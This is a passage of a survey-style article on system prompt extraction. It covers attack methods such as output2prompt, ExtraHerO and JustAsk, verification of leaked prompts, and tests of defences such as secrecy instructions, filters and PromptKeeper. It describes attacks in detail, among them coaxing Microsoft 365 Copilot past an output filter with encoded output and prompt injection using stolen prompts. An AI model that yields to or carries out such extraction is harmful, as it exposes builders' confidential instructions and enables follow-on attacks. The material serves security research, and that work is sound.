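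The output2prompt method sends the assistant four ordinary questions, such as what it can be used for, and collects 64 short answers. A separate model with 222 million parameters then writes the system prompt that probably produced them. The researchers trained this model on 25,000 synthetic system prompts and the answers GPT-3.5 gave under each. Output2prompt needs no token probabilities, unlike an older method that providers can block by withholding them. Because the questions are ordinary, a filter that looks for suspicious requests will not find any.

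Reconstructions usually capture a prompt's meaning but not its wording. For synthetic prompts like those in the reconstruction model's training data, GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions would produce output similar to that of the originals. For 29 real custom GPT prompts, the figure was 66%, and the reconstructions shared few phrases with the originals.

This method cannot recover instructions that did not affect the collected outputs. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user types a certain word, and then as a technology forecaster. If nobody types the word, the reconstruction will omit the forecaster. It would also omit a rule about refunds if nobody asked for a refund.

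### Longer prompts and hidden output

Most of these studies used short prompts. Those in the PLeak collections averaged between 23 and 190 tokens, and output2prompt learned from prompts of about 200. Commercial prompts are often far longer, so Li and colleagues tested whether the older methods still worked on their 150 prompts, which they had sorted into five levels of complexity:

| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
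|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role for the assistant |
| 2 | 250 | A role, plus an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, format and tools, plus steps for reaching a decision |
| 4 | 600 | The same as level 3, plus protective text |
| 5 | 4,000 or more | Real commercial prompts, some with all of these parts |

GPT-4o generated the synthetic prompts. The commercial ones came from public collections of leaked prompts and from deployed services. A leaked prompt may differ from the one the company uses, but that doesn't matter here because the researchers gave it to GPT-4o themselves and so knew exactly what text they were trying to recover.

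Li and colleagues found that an existing extraction method became less accurate as the level rose, and also when they filtered the visible output.

The ExtraHerO method recovers a system prompt one part at a time. It starts from a template of the usual parts, such as role, workflow, tools and output format. One model questions the target about a part, and another compares the answer with the template to identify what is missing, which determines the next question. Later questions quote the parts already recovered so that each one looks like a continuation of the conversation. The method stops when the answers add no new words, and restarts from a different angle when the answers appear to be made up.

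### Scoring a recovered prompt

Li and colleagues score an extraction in three ways. Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original. Functionality is how closely an assistant running on the recovered text behaves like the original assistant. Adversarial utility is how much the recovered text helps with a later attack.

Researchers have often measured fidelity by word overlap, which can be badly misleading. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compare it with two candidate recoveries. One has almost the same wording but tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks. The other is a faithful paraphrase in a different layout. One common score, ROUGE-L, counts the words that two texts share in the same order:

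score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the original + words in the guess)

If "user's" counts as two words, as it does in much scoring software, the original has 22 words and the opposite instruction has 28. They share 21, every word of the original except "should", so the score is 2 × 21 ÷ (22 + 28), or 84%. The faithful paraphrase scores 27% because it expresses the same idea in other words. The opposite instruction also scored higher than the paraphrase on the three other overlap measures that Li and colleagues tried.

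It would even pass the tests in the earlier studies, because it contains 21 of the original's 22 words in order. That is 95%, above the 90% threshold of Zhang and colleagues and the 80% threshold of Wang and colleagues. This weakness probably inflated their results only a little, since a model that repeats its prompt rarely reverses the meaning. Word overlap is less suitable for methods that produce paraphrases, such as output2prompt and ExtraHerO.

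Li and colleagues therefore add two other measures of fidelity. One compares embeddings of the true prompt and the recovered text. The other uses a model to list the prompt's important terms, such as tool names and rules, and counts how many appear in the recovered text.

Both measures have weaknesses, as the researchers' own example of a warehouse stock assistant shows. ExtraHerO recovered the assistant's three tools, its decision steps and its threshold of ten units, and scored 100% on key terms. But it also listed duties that are not in the original prompt, such as regulatory compliance, which the key-term score does not penalise. An older method returned little more than a blank stock report and a request for a product number, yet it scored 83 out of 100 on embedding similarity, almost as high as ExtraHerO's 85.

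Embedding scores can also stay high when content is missing. When Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tried output2prompt on prompts averaging 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204 tokens. The similarity score was 97.4, compared with 97.8 for prompts of the length the method was trained on.

On the chatbot, ExtraHerO recovered 31% of key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best older method. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or desktop computers. The agents read questions displayed on a web page and typed their answers into it. Direct requests recovered no key terms from any agent, and output2prompt recovered some from only one. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%. The lowest figure came from an agent with very long tool descriptions.

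### How far the results carry over to commercial services

Laboratory tests measure fidelity exactly, but only for the models and prompts tested. Models differ greatly. Wang and colleagues found that protective instructions worked for GPT-4 but barely helped Mixtral. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for both their chatbot and their agents, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations.

Hui and colleagues came closest to connecting laboratory results with live services in a test on Poe, a platform where people build and share assistants. They chose 50 assistants whose creators had made the system prompts public, so they could check their results even though they did not control the service or know which model it used. PLeak recovered the exact prompt from 68% of the assistants, compared with 20% for handwritten requests. This is lower than its 82% average in the laboratory but shows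 that the method can work on a live platform. The prompts were short, averaging 97 tokens, and creators who publish their prompts have little reason to protect them. However, Hui and colleagues found no difference between public and confidential settings when they tested an assistant of their own.

### How much a stolen prompt helps an attacker

A competitor could use a stolen prompt to copy a product. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the original and the copy the same ten questions, such as what the assistant's role is and how it would approach a task. ExtraHerO's copies gave the most similar answers. But the questions were deliberately general enough for any assistant to answer, so the test did not measure whether a copy of a stock-management assistant would do that job as well as the original.

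An attacker could also use the extracted prompt to make a later attack more convincing. Li and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that the model follows in place of its own. Their injections had the harmless goal of making the chatbot print a fixed sentence. The table shows the success rate with prompts recovered by each method.

| Source of the stolen prompt | Key terms recovered | Success of the later attack |
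|---|---|---|
| No stolen prompt | None | 13% |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 41% |
| PRSA, which infers a prompt from the style and content of answers | 5% | 53% |
| Direct request | 17% | 54% |
| Request to continue the prompt from its opening words | 20% | 67% |
| T-GPS, which refines a draft prompt step by step | 10% | 71% |
| ExtraHerO | 31% | 77% |

The rise from 13% to 77% may overstate the harm from a stolen prompt, because the attacker's wording also changed. Without the stolen prompt, the attacker told the chatbot to disregard its instructions. With it, the attacker worded the request differently and attached the stolen text. The output2prompt result suggests that the wording mattered, or that attaching almost any related text did. Its prompts contained almost none of the key terms, yet success rose by 27 percentage points, over two-fifths of ExtraHerO's gain. A fairer comparison would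 use the same wording each time and attach an unrelated prompt as a control.

The test on agents is more convincing, because the wording was almost the same in both conditions. The attacker wanted to stop an agent from finishing its user's task, and the stolen prompt contained the name of the action that ends a task. The stolen prompt helps here because an attacker who knows the exact name of a tool can tell the agent to use it. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.5% over older extraction methods.

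*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* cites two similar weaknesses that security researchers have reported in real products. In Windsurf, an AI coding tool, attackers could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a URL-reading tool and obtain confidential configuration files. A 2024 vulnerability in an email assistant let attackers induce it to reveal its prompt and bypass its controls. Neither case shows how much the leaked prompt contributed to the attack. Windsurf's underlying fault was an inadequately protected tool, and an attacker who learned about the tool in some other way could also have misused it.

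## System prompt extraction from commercial services, where the true prompt is hidden

Someone who recovers a prompt from a commercial service usually has no true prompt to compare it with. The text may come from the hidden prompt or from the model's training, or the model may have invented it. Before Richard Weiss recovered a genuine Anthropic document from Claude, he was used to seeing Claude models invent sections of their system message, according to his account quoted in Willison (2025).

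### Ways to check a recovered prompt

The easiest check is to repeat the request. A model samples its tokens at random, so text it improvises tends to change between attempts, and word-for-word agreement over several hundred words is good evidence of a fixed source. Agreement in meaning is much weaker evidence, because a model may describe itself in the same general terms every time without copying anything.

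Extracting the prompt by a second method adds to the evidence, because an error introduced by translating the prompt, for example, is unlikely to recur when the model converts it to another format. Repeating the extraction from a second account can show whether the accounts share the text, but the model could still have invented it.

For some products, outsiders can check a recovered prompt against the vendor's own files. Coding assistants, for example, often run partly on the customer's computer, and their prompts may come with the software. Outsiders can also test whether the service obeys a recovered rule, but this is informative only if the model wouldn't behave that way without the rule. Confirmation from the vendor is the best evidence, but it is rare and may cover only part of the text.

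### JustAsk and its 41 models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of commercial models. Its tool, JustAsk, is an AI agent that questions another model. The agent can choose from 14 kinds of single request and 14 kinds of longer conversation, including the direct requests, format conversions and persuasion also used in laboratory studies. It favours the kinds that have worked so far but also tries ones it has rarely used.

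The results date from January 2026. The researchers reached 41 models through the gateway OpenRouter and allowed 20 attempts on each. They classed 12 as closed, 23 as open and six as community fine-tunes, which are open models that other people have retrained. For 33 of the 41, asking the model once to reflect on its own values and guidelines was enough. Closed models took 4.8 conversational turns on average, and the fine-tunes took 1.3.

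Zheng and colleagues did not have the true prompts for most of these models, so they measured agreement instead. They turned each answer into an embedding and compared pairs of embeddings, with 1 as the highest possible similarity:

consistency score = (similarity between repeats of one method + similarity between different methods) ÷ 2

They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction. They reported a 100% success rate and described the recovery as full or nearly complete because all 41 models reached that score.

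### What the consistency score measures

A worked example from Zheng and colleagues shows the weakness of the score. In one answer, a model describes itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that declines harmful requests. In another, it mentions helpfulness, safety and truthfulness and refuses to help with illegal activities. The two answers score 0.891, which the researchers treat as a confident success, but almost any commercial assistant would give both answers, whatever its hidden prompt contained.

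Averaging also hides disagreement between methods. Repeated answers from GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a similarity of 0.931, but answers to different methods had a similarity of 0.650. The average is 0.791, so the model counted as a success. Five of the 41 models scored below 0.7 on similarity between methods and still counted as successes.

The number of models that pass depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 37 at 0.75 to 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85. According to a note to the full table of results, the researchers recorded agreement between repeats for two models and between methods for 32, but the table gives both scores for all 41.

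Zheng and colleagues also graded the quality of what they recovered. One model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, returned actual prompt text, and twelve returned detailed descriptions with specific rules. The other 28 (68%) returned only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with nearly complete recovery.

Zheng and colleagues report that the score correlated closely with true similarity (0.94) in tests where they knew the prompt. That supports using it on models that have a prompt, but not on models that may have none. A simple control would be to run an open model locally with an empty system prompt and send it the same requests. If it also scored above 0.7, the threshold could not separate extraction from self-description. The researchers report no such control, although they acknowledge that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy for models without a public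 prompt.

### Whether the models had a prompt to reveal

The 41 tests reached the models through an API, not a finished product, so no application builder had added instructions. Any hidden text could only have come from the provider or the gateway. OpenAI does add such text to some API requests, but an open model's weights come without a confidential prompt. Some developers include a short default prompt in the template that formats the model's input, which anyone can read in the published files. A company hosting an open model could add its own instructions, but Zheng and colleagues give no evidence that the hosts of these models did.

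The division into open and closed models is also unreliable. The researchers list Perplexity's Sonar Pro as an open model but elsewhere call Perplexity Sonar closed.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shared its identity and principles but denied having a document it could quote. Zheng and colleagues recorded a success after longer conversations, with a score of 0.874. The denial may have been correct, since Anthropic's published app prompts do not apply to the API. The longest recorded conversation, 11 turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, ended when the model wrote a template that the agent had presented as fictional. Zheng and colleagues believe the template mirrors the real prompt, but they did not have that prompt to compare it with.

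Training could explain most of what the recovered texts have in common. Of the texts from the 41 models and five Claude Code agents, 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% honesty. Zheng and colleagues infer that companies have converged on the same principles in their prompts. But developers also train models on these principles, so a model could recite them without a system prompt.

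The researchers also argue that the texts must be genuine because they follow the structure that earlier work describes, and 91% explicitly state which instructions take priority. But their results table marks such a ranking for only 12 of the 41 models.

### Models that named the wrong developer

Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their maker. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Six never gave the right answer, two gave mixed answers, and three gave the right answer after the agent challenged them with details of the API address. The count may be slightly off, because the list of these models includes one from Morph, a company with no model among the 41.

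Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on other companies' outputs, which fits Bojie Li's finding that some rival models share wrong answers to obscure questions. System prompts usually begin with a line identifying the assistant, and a model given such a line would probably repeat it. A wrong name in an extraction therefore suggests that there was no hidden prompt or that the prompt did not mention the developer.

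StepFun's Step3 is the clearest example, since it called itself a StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI model depending on the method and still passed with a score of 0.770. The 100% figure means that all 11 models gave a fairly stable account of themselves. For most of them, there is no evidence that this account came from a system prompt.

### Comparison with known prompts

JustAsk's results are more convincing where Zheng and colleagues had a real text to check against.

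| System | Source of the real prompt | Similarity to the recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Explore sub-agent | The software package that users install | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's public release | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Google's open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI's open source code | 0.67 |
| Four models with a 1,168-token test prompt | The researchers | 0.73 to 0.81 |

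Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its main agent passes tasks to sub-agents, each with its own prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt as soon as Zheng and colleagues asked for it. The sub-agents refused to disclose theirs until the main agent persuaded them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens, including 1,707 in the main agent's.

Another group had already taken the sub-agents' prompts from the installed package. The recovered prompt for Explore, which searches files without changing them, contained the same prohibitions as the packaged version in different words. Everyone who installs the same version of the package receives the same text. The 0.94 figure applies to one prompt of 439 tokens and does not validate the results for the other 41 models.

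The lower scores are less impressive, because embedding similarity can stay high when much of the content is missing, as it did for the warehouse assistant that Li, Lin and colleagues tested. Elaborate methods also gave limited gains. On Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent making plain requests scored 0.80 after three attempts, while JustAsk scored 0.76. After five attempts, JustAsk moved ahead with 0.87.

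Zheng and colleagues also report similarity to the true prompt for three closed products: 0.62 for Cursor's agent, 0.67 for GitHub's Copilot CLI and 0.68 for Perplexity Sonar. These figures are difficult to interpret because Zheng and colleagues do not explain where the true prompts came from. They also do not report repeating the tests from a second customer's account, so JustAsk does not show that the findings for these products hold across tenants.

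### A genuine document that was not in the prompt

In late 2025, Richard Weiss found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" in what it presented as its system message. He regenerated the answer ten times and saw only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. He concluded that Anthropic had trained the model on the document rather than placing it in the prompt.

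Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, according to Futurism and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. Particle's *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 'Soul' Text Came From Internal Training Guide* reported that she also said such extractions were largely faithful but not always perfectly accurate.

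Anthropic then published the full document, which it calls a constitution, on 21 January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. Comparing Weiss's text with the published version cannot give an exact error rate, because Askell had said in December that the company was still revising the document.

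According to Particle, other users reported reproducing matching passages, which is some direct evidence that the finding held across accounts. This is expected because the document had shaped the model's learned values, and all customers use the same model.

Repetition correctly identified a real text in this case, but the model's output had wrongly presented that text as part of its system message. The same model was one of JustAsk's 41 targets, and the principles in its answers to Zheng and colleagues could easily have come from this training.

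### Text that OpenAI adds to API requests

Willison's 2025 test made it very likely that OpenAI sends GPT-5 a hidden prompt containing the date. Tommy Hughes, another user, recovered a longer text. It described the model as an assistant that customers reach through an API, warned that software might need to read the model's output, and set "oververbosity", or answer length, to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10.

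Willison could not reproduce the text himself but thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had leaked earlier from ChatGPT and because, when he asked the model about its oververbosity setting, it put the level at about 3 out of 10. His question included the unusual word "oververbosity" but not the number, so the match is some evidence. It is not strong evidence, since a model that tries to be concise might guess 3.

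Other customers saw some of the same things:

- **The date.** In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, Andon Labs, which tests models in simulations, reported that GPT-5 mini noticed a conflict between the simulated date of 10 August 2026 and its "system date" of 17 September 2025. Together with Willison's test and the February 2026 test on OpenAI's forum, this makes three separate customers.
- **The opening sentence.** A developer in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* quoted a hidden message that begins with the same sentence as Hughes's text, "You are an AI assistant accessed via an API". The rest is different and sets defaults for formatting, length and tone. OpenAI may have edited the message or may send different versions to different models.
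- **The oververbosity setting.** The evidence that it is the same for other API customers is limited to Hughes's text and Willison's one question.

The date therefore held across tenants, at least on some GPT-5 models. The opening sentence probably did, and the rest is uncertain.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Zenity Labs' *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* describes an extraction from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's own e-mails, files and meetings. When Copilot began to print its prompt, a filter removed the answer, so the researchers asked for the text in encoded form, which the filter let through. They had done this by August 2024, when Zenity's Michael Bargury presented his work on Copilot at the DEF CON security conference (Willison, *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*). The recovered prompt named two functions, one of which, `search_enterprise`,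 appeared to search the company's data. Zenity Labs described the extraction as complete, but later added a note that there was more to the prompt.

Johann, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has followed the same product for longer. The blog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Generated Images Accessible Without Authentication* reports that an earlier version of the prompt listed a single search tool called `enterprise_search`. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) describes a later test, in which Microsoft had blocked the translation method that used to work and Copilot refused to list its tools. A format conversion still produced the tools' names, some of which had changed. The `enterprise_search` tools were now called `office365`.

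Both researchers found that Copilot has a function for searching company data, although they reported the words in its name in a different order. This suggests that different companies' versions of Copilot share the function. Neither researcher compared the full prompts from two companies, so their findings don't show that every company receives the same prompt. Even within one company, the tools vary between products. Johann found that Copilot in Outlook lacked the memory feature that other versions had.

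He also had a practical check on one of the names, `record_memory`. When he placed an instruction naming that tool in a document, Copilot displayed a "Memory updated" notice and stored the false information. This confirms that the memory function exists, though the model might have responded the same way to a slightly wrong name.

Goldberg, in *Exposing Microsoft Copilot's Hidden System Prompt*, describes a separate extraction by the security firm Knostic, which sells protection against such leaks. The recovered text calls the assistant "an AI companion" and lists no tools, so it probably came from a different Copilot product. Goldberg's team relied on two checks:

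- **Retraction.** When the team asked Copilot to translate the text into English, it began and then erased its answer. This shows that a filter reacted, but a filter that looks for text resembling a prompt could react to an invented one as well.
- **Behaviour.** The text told Copilot not to promise that conversations were private and to refer users to Microsoft's privacy policy, and Copilot did so. A cautious model might do the same without the instruction.

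Goldberg concludes that the text is at least part of the real prompt but may include invented passages. The text was also translated at least once, so its exact wording is lost.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, records exercises like these in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS records, lists an August 2024 exercise in which Zenity manipulated Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Zenity Labs, the attack made Copilot give a user false bank details. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* concerns a customer service agent that Zenity built, modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. Both exercises aimed to misuse an assistant, and neither is evidence that a customer recovered another company's instructions.

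### Public collections of extracted prompts

Hobbyists have extracted far more prompts than academics. The best-known collection belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who describes himself as a random guy from Iceland whose hobby is playing with AI. The Washington Post covered his work in May 2026. According to a summary by the Greek news site in.gr, *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), the prompts he collected from popular chatbots range from 2,300 to 27,000 words.

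Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine* counts about 250 files from 12 companies in the collection, from 2024 to 2026. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's own app is 33,800 words long, partly because it includes full technical descriptions of the assistant's tools. This is longer than the newspaper's maximum, possibly because the collection has grown and companies revise their prompts.

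Some of the rules are so specific that a model is unlikely to have made them up. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an instruction not to mention goblins, trolls, raccoons or similar creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI added it after users noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins, according to in.gr and RC Trust, a German research centre whose researcher Anna Neumann spoke to the Post. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool, so outsiders can look for such a rule there. The collection also includes advice to give clear and accessible answers, which any model could produce if asked to make up its instructions.

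A collection of leaked prompts can also make later extractions harder to verify. Developers train models on web text that may include these prompts, so a new model could reproduce an old prompt it saw in training. A match between a fresh extraction and a file in the collection is therefore weaker evidence when the file predates the model's training cutoff. Details that change, such as the current date or a newly added tool, are more useful because the model cannot have learned them in training.

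Some system prompts have leaked through a vendor's website rather than through a model's answers. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its characters, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. With text taken from the website, there is no risk that the model made it up.

For a few products, readers can compare a collected prompt with an official one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing Grok's full prompts and Anthropic with publishing those of its Claude apps. It found no such disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's published prompts omit tool descriptions, so readers cannot check that part of a collected Claude prompt against an official version.

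## Tests of safeguards for system prompts

Anthropic and xAI publish some of their system prompts, but most application builders keep theirs hidden and add safeguards against extraction. Builders can change the prompt's wording or screen user inputs and model outputs. Providers can also train the model to put the builder's instructions first. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but often on small open models and with attacks that weren't designed to beat the safeguard.

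### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal the prompt. This adds a few tokens to each request and needs no access to the model.

Studies disagree about how well it works to instruct a model not to reveal its system prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, but tested them only against requests written by hand. Zhang and colleagues judged them inadequate after extracting "secret" system messages from Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. In *PromptKeeper* (2024), Jiang, Jin and He added such an instruction to the prompts of custom GPTs and ran them on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The instruction worked in 18% of cases when the attacker asked for the prompt, and in none when the attacker asked ordinary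 questions and reconstructed the prompt from the answers.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success, since the same experiment can make an instruction look strong or weak depending on the measure. Li and colleagues tested an instruction against six extraction methods. The share of key terms that their own method, ExtraHerO, recovered fell from 50% to 15%, a drop of 71%. The embedding similarity between the recovered and true prompts fell only from 81 to 73, or 11%.

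Three of the six methods infer a prompt from ordinary answers. Of these, the instruction hindered only T-GPS, whose share of key terms recovered fell from 20% to 13%. Output2prompt and PRSA did poorly with or without the instruction. Output2prompt recovered 1.1% of key terms without it and 1.8% with it, and PRSA recovered 5.4% without it and 7.4% with it. Li and colleagues also point out that none of the six methods was designed to get around a defence.

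### Describing the attacks in the prompt

A longer safeguard instruction tells the model what extraction attempts look like. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four commercial models, using system prompts they already knew. They compared no defence, a generic instruction not to reveal the prompt, and an "attack-aware" prompt that listed 29 kinds of extraction attempt, with signs for recognising them and instructions on how to respond. They scored the results by the embedding similarity between the model's answers and the true prompt.

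| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The generic instruction cut the average score by 6.0%, and the attack-aware prompt cut it by 18.4%. Claude's score rose slightly with the generic instruction, by 0.016, but this may be due to chance.

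These percentages measure how much similarity fell, not the share of prompts that stayed secret. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers could still extract substantial information, because every score stayed above 0.5. But two texts can score well above zero when neither reveals anything about the other. Jiang and colleagues measured this by running a model with no system prompt. Its answers scored 73 out of 100 for similarity to the protected prompt, compared with 91 for a model that had the prompt and no defence. They used a different embedding model, so the 73 does not carry over to Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

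The missing baseline could change the result considerably. If answers from a model without the prompt had scored 0.5, the attack-aware prompt would have removed about 60% of the similarity above that level (from 0.219 to 0.087), and the generic instruction about 20%.

The test also favoured the attack-aware prompt, because it listed the kinds of request that the researchers' own tool uses. An attacker with a new method might do better. The list also adds cost, since the model must read it with every request. The experiment measured only extraction, so it does not show whether the list made the assistants less helpful.

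### Hardening against conversion requests

Sahu and colleagues found that models which refuse to reveal a prompt will often still output it in another format. To prevent this, they propose rewriting the prompt before deployment. They gave each of their test prompts to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, which replaced a loose request for confidentiality with numbered rules that forbid partial disclosure and override any other request from the user. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked when the researchers asked for them in a common configuration-file format.

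| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50% | 29% |

Rewriting helped every model, but GPT-4.1 mini still leaked most of its prompts. Llama 3 leaked one or two more of the 46 prompts than before on each of three encodings that scramble letters or spelling.

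Sahu and colleagues tested the rewritten prompts with a fixed set of requests, so the results do not show what an attacker could achieve by trying new wordings. They noticed that adding a single word to a request could substantially change the leak rate. They did not report whether the assistants still did their jobs, and they used GPT-OSS-120B both to write the new prompts and to judge whether those prompts leaked.

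*PSM* (2025) uses a language model to search for protective wording that reduces leakage while keeping the assistant's answers useful enough. The method only requires sending inputs and reading outputs, so a builder who accesses a model through an API could use it.

### Training models to rank instructions

Providers can train a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a ranking that puts system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above text from tools. If the system prompt includes a confidentiality instruction and the user asks to see the prompt, a model trained this way should follow that instruction.

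This can help only if the model detects the conflict, which it may not do when the user asks for a conversion. Sahu and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat system prompts as privileged instructions or as part of one long input.

OpenAI trains its models to follow a published ranking of instructions, yet in Zheng and colleagues' test, an explicit instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's similarity score only from 0.783 to 0.754. The test does not isolate the effect of the training because it did not include a version of GPT-5.2 without it. Application builders cannot add this safeguard themselves because the provider controls the training.

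### Filters on requests and answers

An input filter checks the user's message before the model sees it. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a filter to rewrite suspicious messages. When one message told the model to ignore its instructions and then check their spelling, the filter removed the first half. It left a polite request to check the instructions' spelling, which still asked the model to reproduce them.

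*Proxy Barrier* uses a second model whose only task is to repeat the user's message. The system blocks the message if it contains a command that distracts this model from repeating it. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness. An ordinary question such as "How can you help me?" would presumably get through because it contains nothing to distract the second model.

The simplest output filters check the answer for text copied from the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocked any answer sharing a run of five words with the prompt, and found that it did not stop extraction in general.

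Paraphrase explains why. Suppose Clerkwell, the imagined contract assistant, has the rule "Refer every dispute over a contract to a human lawyer." If a user gets the model to write "Disagreements about agreements go to qualified staff", the answer gives away the rule without repeating even two words in a row. A French translation would get through too. But the filter would block the helpful answer "You should take this contract to a human lawyer", because its last five words also appear in the rule. Filtering for shorter runs of matching words would catch more leaks but also block more helpful answers.

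A filter that compares meanings instead of words catches some paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues tried one that compared the embeddings of the answer and the prompt. Its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so a French translation of an English prompt could look unrelated to the original.

Filters that look for repeated prompt text cannot catch reconstruction from ordinary answers, because the model never repeats its prompt. Output2prompt works from answers the model is supposed to give, such as Clerkwell telling a user that it can review leases but not employment contracts.

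### Checking whether an answer depends on the prompt

PromptKeeper, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, does not compare the answer with the prompt's text. It asks how likely the model was to write that answer. For each token, it takes the log probability that the model assigned given the system prompt, the question and the answer so far, and averages these:

score = (sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

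The provider collects two sets of these scores in advance, one for answers written with the system prompt and one for answers written without it. A tolerance setting determines how closely a new answer's score must fit the second set. If the fit is too poor, PromptKeeper treats the answer as a leak, and the provider discards it and generates another with a general dummy prompt of the same length as the system prompt.

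Replacing the answer avoids a leak that a refusal would create. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an e-mail assistant that had a secret limit of 100 words. The attacker asked the assistant to state that its limit was a given number, trying numbers between 20 and 200. One version of PromptKeeper returned nothing if it detected a leak. This happened only when the guess was near 100, which revealed the limit. The version with a dummy prompt repeated the attacker's sentence every time.

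The table shows how similar the text the attacker recovered was to the true prompt when Llama 3.1 8B ran the custom GPT prompts. The maximum is 100.

| Safeguard | Attacker asks for the prompt | Attacker asks ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Input filter | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Embedding filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
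| Model has no system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

With PromptKeeper, attackers who asked for the prompt did no better than they would against a model without one. When attackers used ordinary questions, it lowered their score by 5.9 of a possible 7.9 points, or about three-quarters. None of the other safeguards achieved more than a quarter of the possible reduction.

This protection somewhat reduces obedience to the system prompt, because replacement answers do not follow it. A looser tolerance lets more of the original answers through but slightly weakens secrecy. PromptKeeper also needs the model's log probabilities, which many commercial APIs do not provide to builders. For prompts that change with each question, such as those that include retrieved documents, the provider would have to recompute the reference scores every time or find an approximation that takes less compute.

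### Replacing the prompt with an equivalent

Another approach aims to make the text that attackers extract useless to them. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2025) replaces the real system prompt with a proxy that makes the model behave in the same way. Models convert every token into a list of numbers before processing it, and software can search for lists that match no particular words but still produce the right behaviour. When an attacker asks the model to repeat its instructions, the resulting text should not work as a prompt elsewhere.

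Paper Notes' *ProxyPrompt*, a third-party summary, reports a protection rate of 94.70% across 264 configurations, which it says is well above the rates for filters and protective instructions. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* similarly proposes replacing the original prompt, using an obfuscated version. It compares the outputs of the two prompts on eight measures of similarity and reports that the obfuscated version performs as well as the original. It also tests three attacks that try to recover the original prompt from the obfuscated one.

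Ordinary users should notice little difference, because the assistant gives the same answers as before. For the same reason, a proxy offers no obvious protection against methods such as output2prompt, which work from those answers. A proxy made of raw numbers also requires direct access to the model's input layer, so builders who can send only text through an API would have to rely on the provider to install it.

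### Detecting a series of extraction queries

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for patterns across a user's messages. An attacker who keeps rewording a request sends many similar messages, even if each one looks harmless.

AdvGuard works in three stages:

1. A small classifier scores each message and blocks obvious extraction attempts.
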